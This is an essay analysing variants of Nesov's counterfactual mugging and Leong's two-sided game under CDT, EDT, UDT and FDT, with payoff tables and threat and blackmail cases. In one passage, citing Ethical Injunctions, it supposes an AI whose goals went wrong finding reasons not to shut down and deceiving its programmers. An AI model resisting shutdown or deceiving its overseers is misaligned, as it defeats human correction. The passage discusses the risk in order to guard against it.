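Suppose a CDT agent has learned that the coin landed heads. Let p be the probability that the envelope contains a prediction of refusal. The agent treats p as fixed, so its options are worth

EU(pay) = −$1 − p × $1,000,000,

EU(refuse) = −p × $1,000,000.

Refusing leaves the agent a dollar better off, whatever the value of p. The agent may realise that it would have reasoned the same way after tails, in which case p is close to 1 and it is about to lose a million dollars. It still refuses, because paying would not prevent that loss and would cost it another dollar.

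An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about what it would have done on the other side. Let x be the probability that it would have paid there, given that it pays here, and let y be the same probability given that it refuses here. With a perfect Predictor,

EU(pay) = −$1 − (1 − x) × $1,000,000,

EU(refuse) = −(1 − y) × $1,000,000.

The agent pays when

(x − y) × $1,000,000 > $1,

which means that paying must raise the probability that it would have paid on the other side by more than one in a million. With the 2019 stakes, the increase had to be more than one percentage point.

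One in a million is a very low threshold. An agent whose reasons for paying don't depend on how the coin landed should expect that it would have acted on the same reasons after the other result. At these stakes, even the choices of two strangers from different planets might be correlated enough. But the correlation has to exist in the agent's own beliefs. An EDT agent that is already certain whether it would have paid or refused if the coin had landed the other way gives x and y the same value, so it keeps its dollar.

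A UDT agent compares the four policies by the prior and finds that always paying is best. It pays whatever it believes about the resemblance between its two selves. Even the original version of the theory, UDT 1.0, which chooses a single output at a time, has no trouble coordinating them. Paying after heads costs $1 there and saves $1 million after tails, regardless of what the agent would do after tails. By the prior this is a gain of

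0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1 = $499,999.50,

and the same calculation applies to paying after tails.

It is less obvious what Yudkowsky's timeless theory recommends. In the alien thread, one commenter first said that a timeless agent would defect against its other self, for the same reason that it wouldn't pay in Nesov's game. Another reply changed the commenter's mind. The output of the agent's computation affects what its other self would do, which affects the real forecast that Omega makes about that self. The timeless agent can therefore gain something in the real world by cooperating, so it cooperates.

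| Theory | Nesov's game, after tails | High-stakes variant |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Refuse | Refuse |
| EDT | Refuse | Pay, if x − y is above one in a million |
| Updateful FDT | Refuse | Pay, if the two choices are logically linked |
| UDT and FDT | Pay | Pay |

In the high-stakes variant, unlike in Nesov's game, an agent that updates on the coin can still have a reason to pay, because the damage remains possible. Only the CDT agent has to refuse, because it treats the forecast as independent of its choice.

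So the variant is evidence against CDT, but it doesn't establish that agents should be updateless. Leong wanted more from the game, which he offered as an attempt to "explode" separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what is still possible. But an EDT agent that has seen heads can ignore everything that would have happened after tails, except where it bears on what the envelope contains. The agent pays because it doesn't want to lose a million dollars in the actual world.

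### How much this counts against CDT

One reader doubted that the game refuted anything. The reader said that scenarios designed around Omega can exploit CDT, but that this makes CDT "vulnerable but not dominated". Another pointed out that you have to specify the range of problems before you can say whether one decision theory dominates another.

The answer depends on which games are included. In the high-stakes variant alone, UDT's policy does better than CDT's on both sides of the coin. If Nesov's game is included, the CDT agent does better in one situation, when the coin has landed tails. Cousin_it remarked in 2019 that he couldn't think of a game where an agent that ignores the other side of the coin is certain to get more. No such game can exist if the Predictor responds only to policies and the agent's prior is correct, because a policy that did better on both sides would have a higher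 average, and a UDT agent would already have chosen it.

The first reader then asked what the variant should change for someone who already knows that CDT agents lose to Omega. It probably changes little for a philosopher who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Such a philosopher can say that refusers lose the million because of what was in the envelope, and that a refuser would be a dollar richer than a payer whose envelope held the same prediction. That is true, but a reliable Predictor seldom makes the same prediction for both.

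The high-stakes variant should matter more to someone who refuses in Nesov's game, because refusers are richer than payers among the people who actually face the choice there. In Leong's game everyone faces the choice, and refusers end up far poorer. To defend refusing, this person now needs the distinction Schwarz draws for Newcomb's problem between acting rationally and ending up well off.

Another way to resist is to reject perfect predictors. Leong answers that it would be surprising for a decision theory to fail with perfect predictors unless something deeper was wrong with it. He could also have answered that the Predictor needn't be anywhere near perfect. If it is right about every kind of agent with probability r, always paying is the best policy by the prior whenever r is above 50.00005%. For an EDT agent the condition becomes

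(2r − 1) × (x − y) > 1/1,000,000,

so with a Predictor that is right 51% of the time, x − y must exceed 1 in 20,000.

A different reader asked about the halting problem, the result that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. An agent might try to work out what Omega would do while Omega was trying to work out what the agent would do. Leong suggested giving the agent limited time and counting silence as a refusal. The reader replied that the puzzle would then be about how an imperfect reasoner should choose, and the answer would depend on the imperfections. This is a fair objection to a Predictor that must be right about every conceivable agent, but the game requires only one that does slightly better than chance with the agent it faces.

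### Refusing here and paying there

Someone who knows that the coin landed heads may notice that a policy of refusing after heads and paying after tails would cost them nothing. If a rational agent is supposed to choose a policy, why not choose that one?

A critic put this proposal to Leong in the discussion of *Decision Theory is multifaceted*, using the 2019 stakes. The critic agreed that before the toss it is best to pay whichever way the coin lands and receive $9,900. But the critic said that after heads, someone who would have paid after tails can refuse and still collect the full $10,000.

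Leong replied that this works only half the time. A person who settled on the plan in advance would get $10,000 after heads but lose $100 after tails. A person who thinks of it only after seeing heads gets nothing, because the same reasoning would have led them to refuse after tails as well.

The critic answered that Omega would recognise the intention to pay after tails, and questioned why the agent should have to choose one policy at the start and stick to it. The exchange ended without agreement.

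Leong seems right about the intention. One can easily intend to pay in a situation that one already knows won't arise, and the intention may differ greatly from what one would have done on hearing "tails". In the six-step version, the Predictor has also sealed its forecast before the agent learns the result, so a plan made afterwards cannot influence it.

The critic's agent compares whole policies, but only after ruling out tails, so it isn't updateless. It picks "refuse on heads, pay on tails". If the coin had landed tails, it would have picked "pay on heads, refuse on tails". Either way it refuses, because the policy it picks calls for paying only on the outcome that didn't happen.

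Still, the game doesn't require an agent to treat heads and tails alike. Somebody could have a lifelong superstition against handing over money after heads but not after tails. In the high-stakes variant, they would pay nothing if the coin landed heads and lose $1,000,001 if it landed tails.

Another of Leong's readers looked for a way to get the benefit of a mixed policy without the risk. If the universe is deterministic, the coin could have landed the other way only if the starting conditions or the laws of physics had been different. Suppose the Predictor works out the alternative case by crudely adding spin to the coin, with no physical cause. An agent watching closely would see the coin do something impossible and know that the case was imagined. The agent could then pay in the imagined case, refuse in reality and receive the full $10,000. Leong answered by having the coin tossed out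 of sight.

### The self that doesn't exist

Some people think they have no reason to pay in this game. A commenter under *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner’s Dilemma* argued that the person who would have seen the other side of the coin doesn't exist, and that punishment can only happen through that person. On this view nobody is ever punished, so one might as well keep the dollar.

Leong's first reply conceded too much by agreeing that the damage happens only in the hypothetical case. He added that, from the perspective of that case, reality is the hypothetical one. This didn't persuade the commenter, who still held that the other case didn't exist.

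A later reply is more convincing. By announcing that they would refuse, the commenter has revealed what they would have done had the coin landed the other way. The Predictor forecasts this correctly and harms the real person. Although the choice it forecasts is hypothetical, the forecast is a fact about the actual world. The forecast and the person's actual choice both result from the same way of deciding, so the person should be able to foresee the punishment.

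Employers who use honesty tests do something similar. If a reliable test shows that an applicant would steal when left alone with the till, they reject the applicant, even though the theft never takes place.

The reply shows that refusing has a cost, but not that the commenter should pay. A CDT agent can accept the reply, expect to lose the million dollars, and still refuse because paying won't change what is in the envelope. That conclusion requires a further argument, either that an agent should consider what its choice indicates about the forecast or that it should choose by policy.

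The commenter eventually wondered whether they had misunderstood the problem or its wording. Leong admitted that he had probably added to the confusion by editing the description during the discussion, and he put in the list of steps to make the order clear.

### Back to the one-sided game

Leong concluded from the 2019 game that agents should pay in Nesov's game too. People who refuse Nesov's Predictor often rely on the principle that an agent should consider only alternatives consistent with what it knew before deciding. After tails, this excludes the case where the coin landed heads. Leong argued that the same principle would make an agent refuse on both sides of the two-sided game, and so miss out on $9,900 however the coin landed. If so, the principle is unreliable, and refusers in Nesov's game can't appeal to it.

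A critic replied that the principle doesn't require refusal in the two-sided game. An agent can treat it as fixed that the coin landed heads and still expect its choice to match the Predictor's forecast about tails. The critic imagined twins playing a prisoner's dilemma in two rooms, one with green walls and one with blue. The twins should expect to make the same choice despite the colours, and the result of a coin toss is the same kind of difference. An agent that pays for this reason is acting for its own benefit. It can't benefit by paying in Nesov's game, because Nesov stipulated in *Counterfactual Mugging* that the choice changes nothing else in reality. An agent can therefore consistently pay in the two-sided game and refuse in the original.

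Leong accepted that paying in one game doesn't commit an agent to paying in the other. He also admitted that his argument needed the further assumption that the choices after heads and after tails are independent, and he came to agree with the critic about the symmetrical game. To repair the argument, he proposed that the Predictor ask for $100 after heads and $200 after tails. An agent that decides consistently might pay the smaller amount and refuse the larger, so it can't assume that its two choices would match. Leong suspected that the agent would then have to compare whole policies.

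With those numbers, the repair probably fails. An EDT agent pays $100 after heads if paying raises the probability of the reward by more than one percentage point, and pays $200 after tails if paying raises that probability by more than two. Most agents willing to pay $100 in the hope of $10,000 would also pay $200, so the two choices would still be closely correlated.

An EDT agent does worse when the gap between the two requests is wider. Suppose the Predictor asks for $1 after heads and $9,999 after tails, and the reward is still $10,000. An agent that always pays ends up $9,999 richer after heads and $1 richer after tails, so it does better than an agent that always refuses in both cases. UDT recommends always paying, though under the prior this is worth only 50¢ more in expectation than paying just the $1 request. An EDT agent asked for $9,999 will pay only if paying raises the probability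 of the reward by more than 99.99 percentage points. It refuses, because it might well have paid $1 after heads even if it refuses now. If it knows this about itself, it doesn't expect the reward after heads, so it refuses to pay the $1 too and gets nothing in either case.

The uneven game is therefore evidence against EDT as well as CDT, but it doesn't show that agents should pay in Nesov's game. An agent could pay only when a policy of paying leaves it better off, in every situation where it might be asked, than a policy of always refusing. Such an agent would pay in all these two-sided games but refuse Nesov's Predictor. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski says one can construct theories that handle all-upside cases updatelessly but not mixed-upside ones, and gives asymptotic decision theory as an example.

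Leong thought that an exception for cases resembling a prisoner's dilemma would be unprincipled. That may be a fair criticism of a rule invented to make the exception, but it doesn't apply to EDT, which uses the same rule in both games. EDT gets different answers because the agent's own money is at stake in only one of them.

A dispute in the alien thread involved the same difference. One participant claimed that a timeless agent could be made to pay even in Nesov's game, if its diagram of what depends on its choice explicitly included the world where the coin landed the other way. Another objected that this just changes what the agent wants, and that the hard case is an agent that cares only about the real world. In the two-sided game, an agent that cares only about the real world already has reason to pay.

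Cousin_it had another argument, which applies directly to Nesov's game. Suppose that before the toss, agents can bet on the coin at even odds. A refuser who doesn't bet ends up with $0 on either side. A payer can bet $5,050 on tails and finish with

heads: $10,000 − $5,050 = $4,950,

tails: $5,050 − $100 = $4,950.

If the refuser does bet, the payer can adjust its own bet to stay $4,950 ahead whether the coin lands heads or tails.

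Leong objected that Nesov's agent can't bet because it doesn't hear about the game until after the toss. Even an agent that did bet would face the same problem after tails, because it would already have won its $5,050 and would keep all of it by refusing to pay.

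## Threats and the credibility of high stakes

Nesov's Predictor gives money to people who would pay, while the Predictor in the high-stakes variant harms people who would refuse. Most people feel differently about a reward and a threat, even though swapping one for the other doesn't change which policy is better if the Predictor plays with everyone.

In the one-sided game, let R be what the agent gets after heads if the Predictor forecast payment, and S what it gets if the Predictor forecast refusal. With a fair coin and a perfect Predictor, paying is the better policy when

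0.5 × (R − S) > 0.5 × $100.

Only the difference between R and S matters. In Nesov's game, R is $10,000 and S is $0. Suppose the Predictor instead gives payers nothing after heads and takes $10,000 from refusers, so that R is $0 and S is −$10,000:

| Game | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Advantage of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for payers | +$4,950 | $0 | $4,950 |
| Punishment for refusers | −$50 | −$5,000 | $4,950 |

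CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay after tails in both games. The swap could matter to someone who would be hurt more by losing $10,000 than helped by winning it, but that would only strengthen the case for paying.

A payer would, however, want to meet the first Predictor and avoid the second, because it expects to gain $4,950 from the first and lose $50 to the second. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, similarly compares extortion with trade. The two have the same payoff structure, because in both the parties bargain over how much one will pay to avoid an outcome that is worse for both. The essay distinguishes them using a default option, which it describes as vague. Trade leaves both sides better off than the default, while extortion threatens to leave the victim worse off. If the default is never meeting the Predictor, an agent facing a threat has a reason to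 care whether its policy affects its chances of being a target.

### A blackmailer who chooses targets

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a case in which it does. In the Counterfactual Blackmail problem, an artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. An honest researcher gets hold of its source code and can predict perfectly what it will do. The researcher has also written a computer virus that would crash the market, costing the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse and releases the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay.

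Once the researcher has released the virus, a CDT agent pays $100 million because refusing would lose it at least $150 million. The researcher foresees this and so releases the virus. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the researcher foresees that too and doesn't release it.

| Policy | Does the researcher release the virus? | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if blackmailed | Yes | −$100 million |
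| Refuse if blackmailed | No | $0 |

Though a CDT agent would pay, a UDT agent therefore refuses. It follows the same rule that makes it hand over money in Nesov's game. Soares and Fallenstein say that a UDT agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction.

With a perfect forecaster, refusers never actually have to refuse. If the forecaster can make mistakes, a refuser may face a live virus, and refusing will then cost it at least $50 million more than paying. That extra loss corresponds to the $100 that payers give up after tails in Nesov's game.

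A CDT agent that foresaw the threat would pay to bind itself to refuse, provided it could do so before the researcher took its code. Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem removes that opportunity. The agent can modify itself only after the researcher has stolen its original code, though still before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. If the agent would use this chance to commit itself to refusing, the researcher can work that out from the original code and will not release the virus.

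The CDT agent declines to change because it regards the researcher's prediction as independent of what it does now. If it expects the researcher to predict payment, it expects the virus to arrive either way, and to lose $150 million if it refuses and $100 million if it pays. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it could be willing to spend $49 million to avoid the modification that would have saved it. Updateless CDT also pays in this problem, although it refuses in the first one. UDT refuses in both because it takes the prediction to follow logically from its own choice.

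EDT has trouble with another of their cases, Evidential Blackmail. The agent believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. In the message, the researcher explains all this and asks for the $100 million.

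On receiving it, an EDT agent reasons that paying would be proof that there is no scandal, so it pays. But paying has no effect on the scandal. Payers lose an average of

0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million,

while refusers lose only 0.004 × $150 million, or $600,000. Here CDT gives the profitable answer, as does any theory that chooses the policy before the message arrives and treats the scandal as unrelated to that policy.

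### A test for both kinds of threat

Paying is the better policy in the high-stakes variant and refusing is better in Counterfactual Blackmail, but one calculation covers both. Let d be the probability that someone runs the scheme on a refuser, and e the probability that they run it on a payer. In the high-stakes variant, an agent that always pays loses $1 whenever it is a target, and one that always refuses loses $1,000,000. Paying is therefore the better policy when

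d × $1,000,000 > e × $1.

If the Predictor plays with everyone, d and e are both 1 and paying is far better. If it approaches only payers, d is 0 and refusers lose nothing, so refusing is better.

For Counterfactual Blackmail, taking the damage to be exactly $150 million, the condition is

d × $150 million > e × $100 million,

so paying is better only if refusers are more than two thirds as likely as payers to be targets. The table shows how the answer depends on who the targets are:

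| Scheme | d | e | Payer's expected loss | Refuser's expected loss | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, everyone a target | 1 | 1 | $1 | $1,000,000 | Pay |
| High stakes, only payers | 0 | 1 | $1 | $0 | Refuse |
| High stakes, payers and 1 refuser in 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | $1 | $1,000 | Pay |
| Virus, everyone a target | 1 | 1 | $100 million | $150 million | Pay |
| Virus, only payers | 0 | 1 | $100 million | $0 | Refuse |
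| Virus, payers and 1 refuser in 10 | 0.1 | 1 | $100 million | $15 million | Refuse |

In the third row, the Predictor approaches refusers a thousand times less often than payers, yet paying is still better because the demand is so small compared with the damage. Suppose a blackmailer targets everyone it expects to pay, and predicts each agent correctly with probability r, whether that agent pays or refuses. Then e = r and d = 1 − r. Against the virus, refusing is the better policy once r is above 60%. Against a $1 demand backed by $1 million of damage, refusing is better only if r is above about 99.9999%.

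This affects Schwarz's $1 blackmail example, in which the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, a blackmailer who is right 99.9% of the time is not reliable enough to make refusal the better policy, so an updateless agent would pay too. Schwarz and functional decision theory disagree in this case only if the blackmailer almost never wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay.

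Threats and rewards also differ in this calculation. Suppose Nesov's Predictor chose its players, approaching payers with probability e and refusers with probability d. Payers would gain e × $4,950 on average and refusers would gain nothing, whatever d was. Choosing players this way can reduce the advantage of paying, but it can't make refusing better unless someone also rewards refusers, as No-mega does.

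### Is the high-stakes variant extortion?

The reader of *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* who saw extortion in Leong's new version based the objection on Yudkowsky's view that one should accept bribes but not give in to extortion. Accepting a bribe encourages people to offer more bribes, which is good, whereas paying an extortionist encourages more extortion. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that this risk of further extortion may explain many people's strong intuition against giving in. Paying a $10,000 demand can cost much more than $10,000 in total if it attracts further threats.

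Leong called this a good point and answered it with three stipulations: nobody will ever know what the agent did, the agent can't discourage the Predictor, and the Predictor will never do anything like this again. The first and last remove the usual harms of a reputation for giving in. But they aren't enough by themselves, because refusing would still be the better policy in Counterfactual Blackmail even if the blackmail were secret and happened only once. The researcher decides whether to act after reading the agent's code, so a policy of refusing can deter the researcher even if nobody sees the agent refuse.

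The stipulation that the agent can't discourage the Predictor is the one that answers the objection. It makes d equal to e, so an agent that refuses on principle loses $1 million to save $1. Leong is entitled to stipulate this, but anyone who feels that paying would be weak may be imagining a Predictor that would have stayed away from a refuser.

A real blackmailer may also try to make d equal to e by committing to carry out threats against both payers and refusers. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even when the blackmailer and victim can read each other's source code. The victim might commit to refusing, so that the blackmailer gives up, or the blackmailer might commit to following through, so that the victim pays. Soares and Fallenstein avoid this difficulty by making their researcher cautious and letting only the researcher read the other side's code.

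Commitment would be expensive for that researcher, who gains $100 million from each agent that pays but loses $150 million for each one that refuses. If a fraction s of agents pay, releasing the virus on all of them is profitable on average only when

s × $100 million > (1 − s) × $150 million,

which requires s to be above 60%. Enough refusers would therefore protect everyone, including payers. Leong mentions no cost to his Predictor for doing damage, so no number of refusers would give it a reason to stop.

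A threat also has to be one that the threatener would carry out. In a comment on topynate's *Precommitting to paying Omega* (2009), brianm compared paying Omega with nuclear retaliation. Once the enemy has attacked, retaliating kills millions of innocent people and helps nobody, so it resembles paying after tails. But an enemy that foresees retaliation has a reason not to attack. brianm argued that the only way to be sure no test will expose a bluff is not to bluff, which is why one would appoint officers who really would fire and use simulated launches to weed out the rest. Like Nesov's payer, the threatener must then decide whether to carry out a harmful act when being willing to do it can no longer help.

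### When the price is fifteen murders

Raising the stakes can also make the Predictor harder to believe. In a comment on *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reader kept Nesov's coin toss but changed the stakes. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega might have explained how to build a safe artificial general intelligence, but instead it asks you to murder 15 people. A second reader had Omega ask for the destruction of the observable universe, in exchange for the chance that Omega would have filled ten regions of that size with what humanity would ideally want.

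One commenter drew on Yudkowsky's essay *Ethical Injunctions* to argue that raising the stakes like this doesn't work, because if you seem to be facing such a choice, you are more likely to have gone insane than to have really received the offer from Omega. Another commenter responded that, by this standard, you might as well conclude that you are insane as soon as you meet Omega. A third called the argument a dodge and asked what the answer would be for someone who wasn't insane.

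Ordinary doubt about the offer is easy to add to the calculation. Let c be the probability, once someone has asked for $100, that they are the real Predictor. If they are a fraud, there was never any reward on the other side of the coin. Paying is then the better policy when

c × $10,000 > $100,

or when c is above 1%. If both amounts are a thousand times larger, the threshold is still 1%. So higher stakes weaken the case for paying only if they make the offer less believable, which they probably do, because a larger payment attracts more frauds and fewer beings could provide the larger reward.

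The high-stakes variant has a much lower threshold, because the damage is large but the payment is small. Paying $1 is worthwhile if the chance that the demand is genuine is above one in a million. A stranger can exploit this by claiming to be able to do a billion dollars of damage, which is just as easy to say and lowers the threshold to one in a billion. The agent will pay anyone who names a large enough figure unless its belief in such claims falls at least as fast as the claimed damage rises. Willingness to pay also attracts frauds, who have no interest in people who won't pay.

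One participant in the murder discussion tried to remove this doubt by imagining "the most inconvenient possible world", in which everyone knows about Omega, Omega has long kept promises of this kind, and believing in it isn't a sign of madness. This deals well with the suspicion that the offer is fake, but it requires assuming a lot. Another commenter, who said they would commit the murders, admitted that trusting Omega at such stakes was a big assumption and would affect many of their other beliefs.

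### Doubting one's own reasoning

*Ethical Injunctions* is mainly about a different doubt, whether your own reasoning is sound, which Omega's good record doesn't remove. Yudkowsky proposes that you should never murder an innocent person who has helped you, even if it is the right thing to do, because it is far more likely that you have made a mistake. He gives two reasons for such rules. Human minds are prone to corruption, so a person who concludes that they should rob banks for the greater good has probably made a mistake. Some kinds of action also occasionally end in disaster for reasons the person's calculations left out.

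Yudkowsky argues that taking these risks into account and calculating again may not help, because the second calculation may be corrupted too. He imagines an unfinished AI with a rule to shut itself down if it ever decides that deceiving its programmers is right. The rule has to operate automatically, because an AI whose goals had gone wrong would probably find a reason not to shut down.

Such a rule is itself a policy chosen in advance, and it requires the agent to ignore what later looks like the best act. An updateless agent can therefore refuse to murder 15 people without making an exception to its theory. Its prior should include cases where it has misunderstood the situation or made an error in its argument, and cases where Omega's offer is exactly as described. If the mistaken cases are common enough, the best policy is never to kill because of an argument like this one. The same caution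 matters much less when a mistake would cost only $100.

In the most inconvenient world, the agent knows that Omega is honest and that it is sane to believe this. The agent may still be mistaken in inferring that it should carry out a harmful act because the policy requiring it is good. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that injunctions should hold in every state of knowledge, so his essay doesn't settle what someone with no reason to doubt that inference should do. The example also raises a moral question that Nesov's doesn't, because the agent would be killing people who never agreed to the gamble rather than giving up its own money.

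In the other 2009 thread, brianm and topynate considered whether a person could keep such a commitment. brianm suggested that the discomfort of breaking one's word could make a person pay $100, but expected this to fail if the request was murder, because it might be easier to live with having deceived oneself than with having killed 15 people. topynate agreed that people probably have an inbuilt urge to follow through on threats, but doubted that it was strong enough for murder. A reliable Predictor would foresee that the people they described would not follow through, and would offer them nothing after heads.

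## When the coin or the prediction is already known

In his exchange with the critic of the 2019 game, Leong tried to state exactly the assumption behind refusing in Nesov's game. Under this assumption, which he called Principle F, any fact F that an agent knows before it decides must be true in every alternative it compares.

In Nesov's game, the agent knows that the coin landed tails. No alternative consistent with that fact includes a reward, so an agent that follows Principle F would refuse to pay, even if the reward were $10 billion.

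The high-stakes variant is less straightforward. Suppose the coin lands heads. Principle F requires heads in every alternative, but the damage depends on what the agent would have done after tails, which it doesn't know before deciding. It can fill this gap in several ways:

| What the agent assumes about its choice after tails | Pay now | Refuse now |
|---|---|---|
| It would match the choice after heads | −$1 | −$1,000,000 |
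| It would pay, whatever it does now | −$1 | $0 |
| It would refuse, whatever it does now | −$1,000,001 | −$1,000,000 |

The coin has landed heads in all three rows, so Principle F can't be used to choose between them. An agent pays if it assumes the first row and refuses if it assumes either of the others.

Leong wanted to treat the two choices as independent because he thought an agent comparing its options should set aside what it knows about how it decides. Otherwise, an agent that knows it always maximises utility could rule out every option but one and have nothing left to compare. This is a reason for treating the present choice as open, but not for treating it as independent of the other. Leong later granted that an agent might know its two choices will match without yet knowing what they will be.

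### Facts that depend on the choice

The critic also objected that Principle F treats all known facts alike. Under Principle F, Parfit's hitchhiker is in town in every alternative, so refusing to pay is better, and a hitchhiker who reasons this way never gets the ride. The critic held that being in town depends logically on the hitchhiker's choice, while the result of Nesov's coin toss doesn't depend on anyone's choice.

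One could therefore narrow the principle so that an agent holds fixed only the known facts that don't depend on its decision. The hitchhiker can then pay the driver, while Nesov's agent still refuses to pay. This suits people who want both results, and they don't have to explain why a rational traveller should die in the desert.

The narrower principle also has a problem if the driver never makes a mistake. A hitchhiker who would refuse to pay is then never in town, so it is unclear what "would refuse in town" means. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Leong points out that supposing this hitchhiker is in town is contradictory, and that anything follows from a contradiction. The problem disappears if the driver errs once in 10,000 times, because the refuser could then get a lift by mistake. Leong doesn't want to rely on this, since an agent might reasonably treat a perfect predictor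 differently from a nearly perfect one.

His solution is to ask how the agent responds to an input. The driver gives the hitchhiker's decision procedure the observation "you are in town" and sees whether it returns "pay". No contradiction arises, because a procedure can process an observation that would never be true of the agent using it. Leong later noticed that Dai's theory already works similarly, because a UDT policy includes entries for observations that the agent could never make.

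### Opening the envelope

In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, the Predictor keeps its envelope sealed until the agent has chosen. Suppose instead that it opens the envelope before the agent chooses, and would do so whichever way the coin landed. Leong's post doesn't cover this case, so the results below extend his rules.

The agent now knows, before it decides, whether the damage is coming:

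| What the envelope says about the other side | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The agent would have paid | −$1 | $0 |
| The agent would have refused | −$1,000,001 | −$1,000,000 |

Refusing is a dollar better in both rows, so a CDT agent refuses, as it did when the envelope was sealed. An EDT agent now refuses too. It could pay when the envelope was sealed because paying raised the probability that it would have paid on the other side. Once the envelope is open, that probability is already 0 or 1, and nothing the agent does can raise it.

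If an agent refuses whatever it sees, the Predictor can be correct only by predicting refusal. The agent opens the envelope, finds that prediction, and keeps its dollar, but it loses $1 million whichever way the coin landed. The same EDT agent could have lost only a dollar if the envelope had stayed shut. It would therefore pay almost $999,999 beforehand to keep the envelope shut however the coin landed, much as an EDT agent facing two transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold.

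A UDT agent still pays the dollar after reading that it would have paid on the other side, even though it knows that no damage is coming. That knowledge makes paying look stranger than it does with a sealed envelope. But an agent that would keep the dollar in that position on both sides of the coin loses at least $500,000.50 on average, while an agent that always pays loses $1. If the Predictor makes mistakes, always paying still beats always refusing as long as the Predictor does slightly better than chance, as with the sealed envelope.

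Leong offered the game as an argument against separability, and the argument is stronger if the envelope is opened before the agent chooses. The damage is then already either certain or impossible, so the agent can't both respect separability and pay, as it can when the envelope is sealed.

Principle F in its original form now requires refusing, because the prediction is one of the known facts. The narrower version may not require this, because if the agent's choices on the two sides are logically linked, the prediction depends on the choice, as the hitchhiker's ride does, and the agent needn't hold it fixed.

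Even this game doesn't require an agent to be updateless about everything. An EDT agent could take account of how the coin landed but ignore the known prediction, choosing as if the envelope were still sealed. It would pay in the open game, provided it thinks its two choices are sufficiently correlated, but refuse in Nesov's game because it knows that the coin landed tails.

### Policies that no prediction fits

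With the envelope open, an agent can make its choice depend on what the Predictor wrote. For each result of the coin flip, it can pay regardless, refuse regardless, match the prediction (paying if the Predictor wrote "would have paid" and refusing otherwise), or do the opposite of the prediction. Four options for each of the two results give sixteen possible policies.

The predictions also form a loop. After heads, the envelope describes what the agent would have done after tails. The agent would have made that choice on reading another envelope, which describes what it does after heads. The Predictor has to find a pair of predictions that are both true. The table gives each policy's value by the prior, with a fair coin:

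| | Tails: pay | Tails: refuse | Tails: copy | Tails: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads: pay** | −$1 | −$500,000.50 | −$1 | −$500,000.50 |
| **Heads: refuse** | −$500,000.50 | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$500,000.50 |
| **Heads: copy** | −$1 | −$1,000,000 | −$1 or −$1,000,000 | No true prediction |
| **Heads: reverse** | −$500,000.50 | −$500,000.50 | No true prediction | −$500,000.50 |

No policy does better than always paying. Two other policies do equally well, because they differ from it only in what the agent would do if it read "would have refused", and it never reads that.

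An agent that copies the prediction on both sides is in a riskier position. If both envelopes read "would have paid", it pays on both sides, and if both read "would have refused", it refuses on both. The predictions are true in either case, and Leong's rules don't determine which pair the Predictor writes. So a person who decides to pay only if the Predictor expects it may lose a dollar or a million dollars, and paying regardless of the prediction removes that risk.

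Now suppose an agent copies the prediction after heads and reverses it after tails. The envelope it sees after heads will be wrong whichever prediction it contains. If that envelope reads "would have paid", the agent pays. The envelope after tails would therefore have read "would have paid", and the agent would have reversed this and refused. If the envelope after heads reads "would have refused", the agent refuses. The envelope after tails would therefore have read "would have refused", and the agent would have reversed this and paid.

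*Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* discusses a simpler form of this difficulty. Dorst considers an intelligence that knows the laws of nature and the initial conditions, and so could apparently predict everything in a deterministic world. Yet it would be easy to build a device that falsifies any prediction about itself that someone reveals to it. Dorst argues that the existing solutions to this paradox are inadequate. In the coin game, contrariness alone isn't enough to defeat the Predictor. If an agent reverses the prediction on both sides, the two reversals cancel over the full loop, so there are true predictions about it.

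A Predictor that reveals its forecasts therefore can't be right about every possible agent. One could exclude the two policies that cause the problem, or have the Predictor write "would have refused" whenever no true prediction exists. Under the second rule, an agent with either policy would lose $1,000,000.50 on average, which is worse than always refusing, so an agent can't gain by adopting one. Sealing the envelope avoids the problem, since an agent can't copy or reverse a prediction it hasn't read.

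The outcome also depends on which counterfactual case the Predictor considers. If it always opened the envelope in reality but forecast what the agent would have done with a sealed one, an agent with a policy of paying when the envelope is sealed and refusing when it is open would keep its dollar and escape the damage every time.

### What the agent knew from the start

The argument for the policy of paying needs a prior that gives heads a real chance. If the agent has always been certain that the coin would land tails, the calculation from the prior gives

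EU(pay) = 0 × $10,000 + 1 × (−$100) = −$100,

and refusing is worth $0. A UDT agent with that prior refuses, without having updated on anything. Strict certainty isn't necessary either, since paying is the worse policy whenever the prior probability of heads is below 1/101.

The answer can therefore depend on which prior counts. Suppose an engineer designs an agent on Sunday, someone tosses the Predictor's coin on Monday, and the engineer activates the agent on Tuesday. The agent's memory already contains a fairly reliable news story that the coin landed tails, which leaves a 0.5% chance of heads. On Wednesday, the Predictor arrives and confirms that the coin landed tails.

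| Prior taken from | Probability of heads | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday, when the engineer designs the agent | 50% | +$4,950 | $0 |
| Tuesday, when the agent comes into existence | 0.5% | −$49.50 | $0 |
| Wednesday, when the agent first hears of the game | 0% | −$100 | $0 |

The engineer would have wanted the agent to pay, but the agent should refuse if it judges by the first beliefs it ever had. Both are choosing the best policy according to a prior, and Dai's formula for UDT doesn't specify which date's prior to use.

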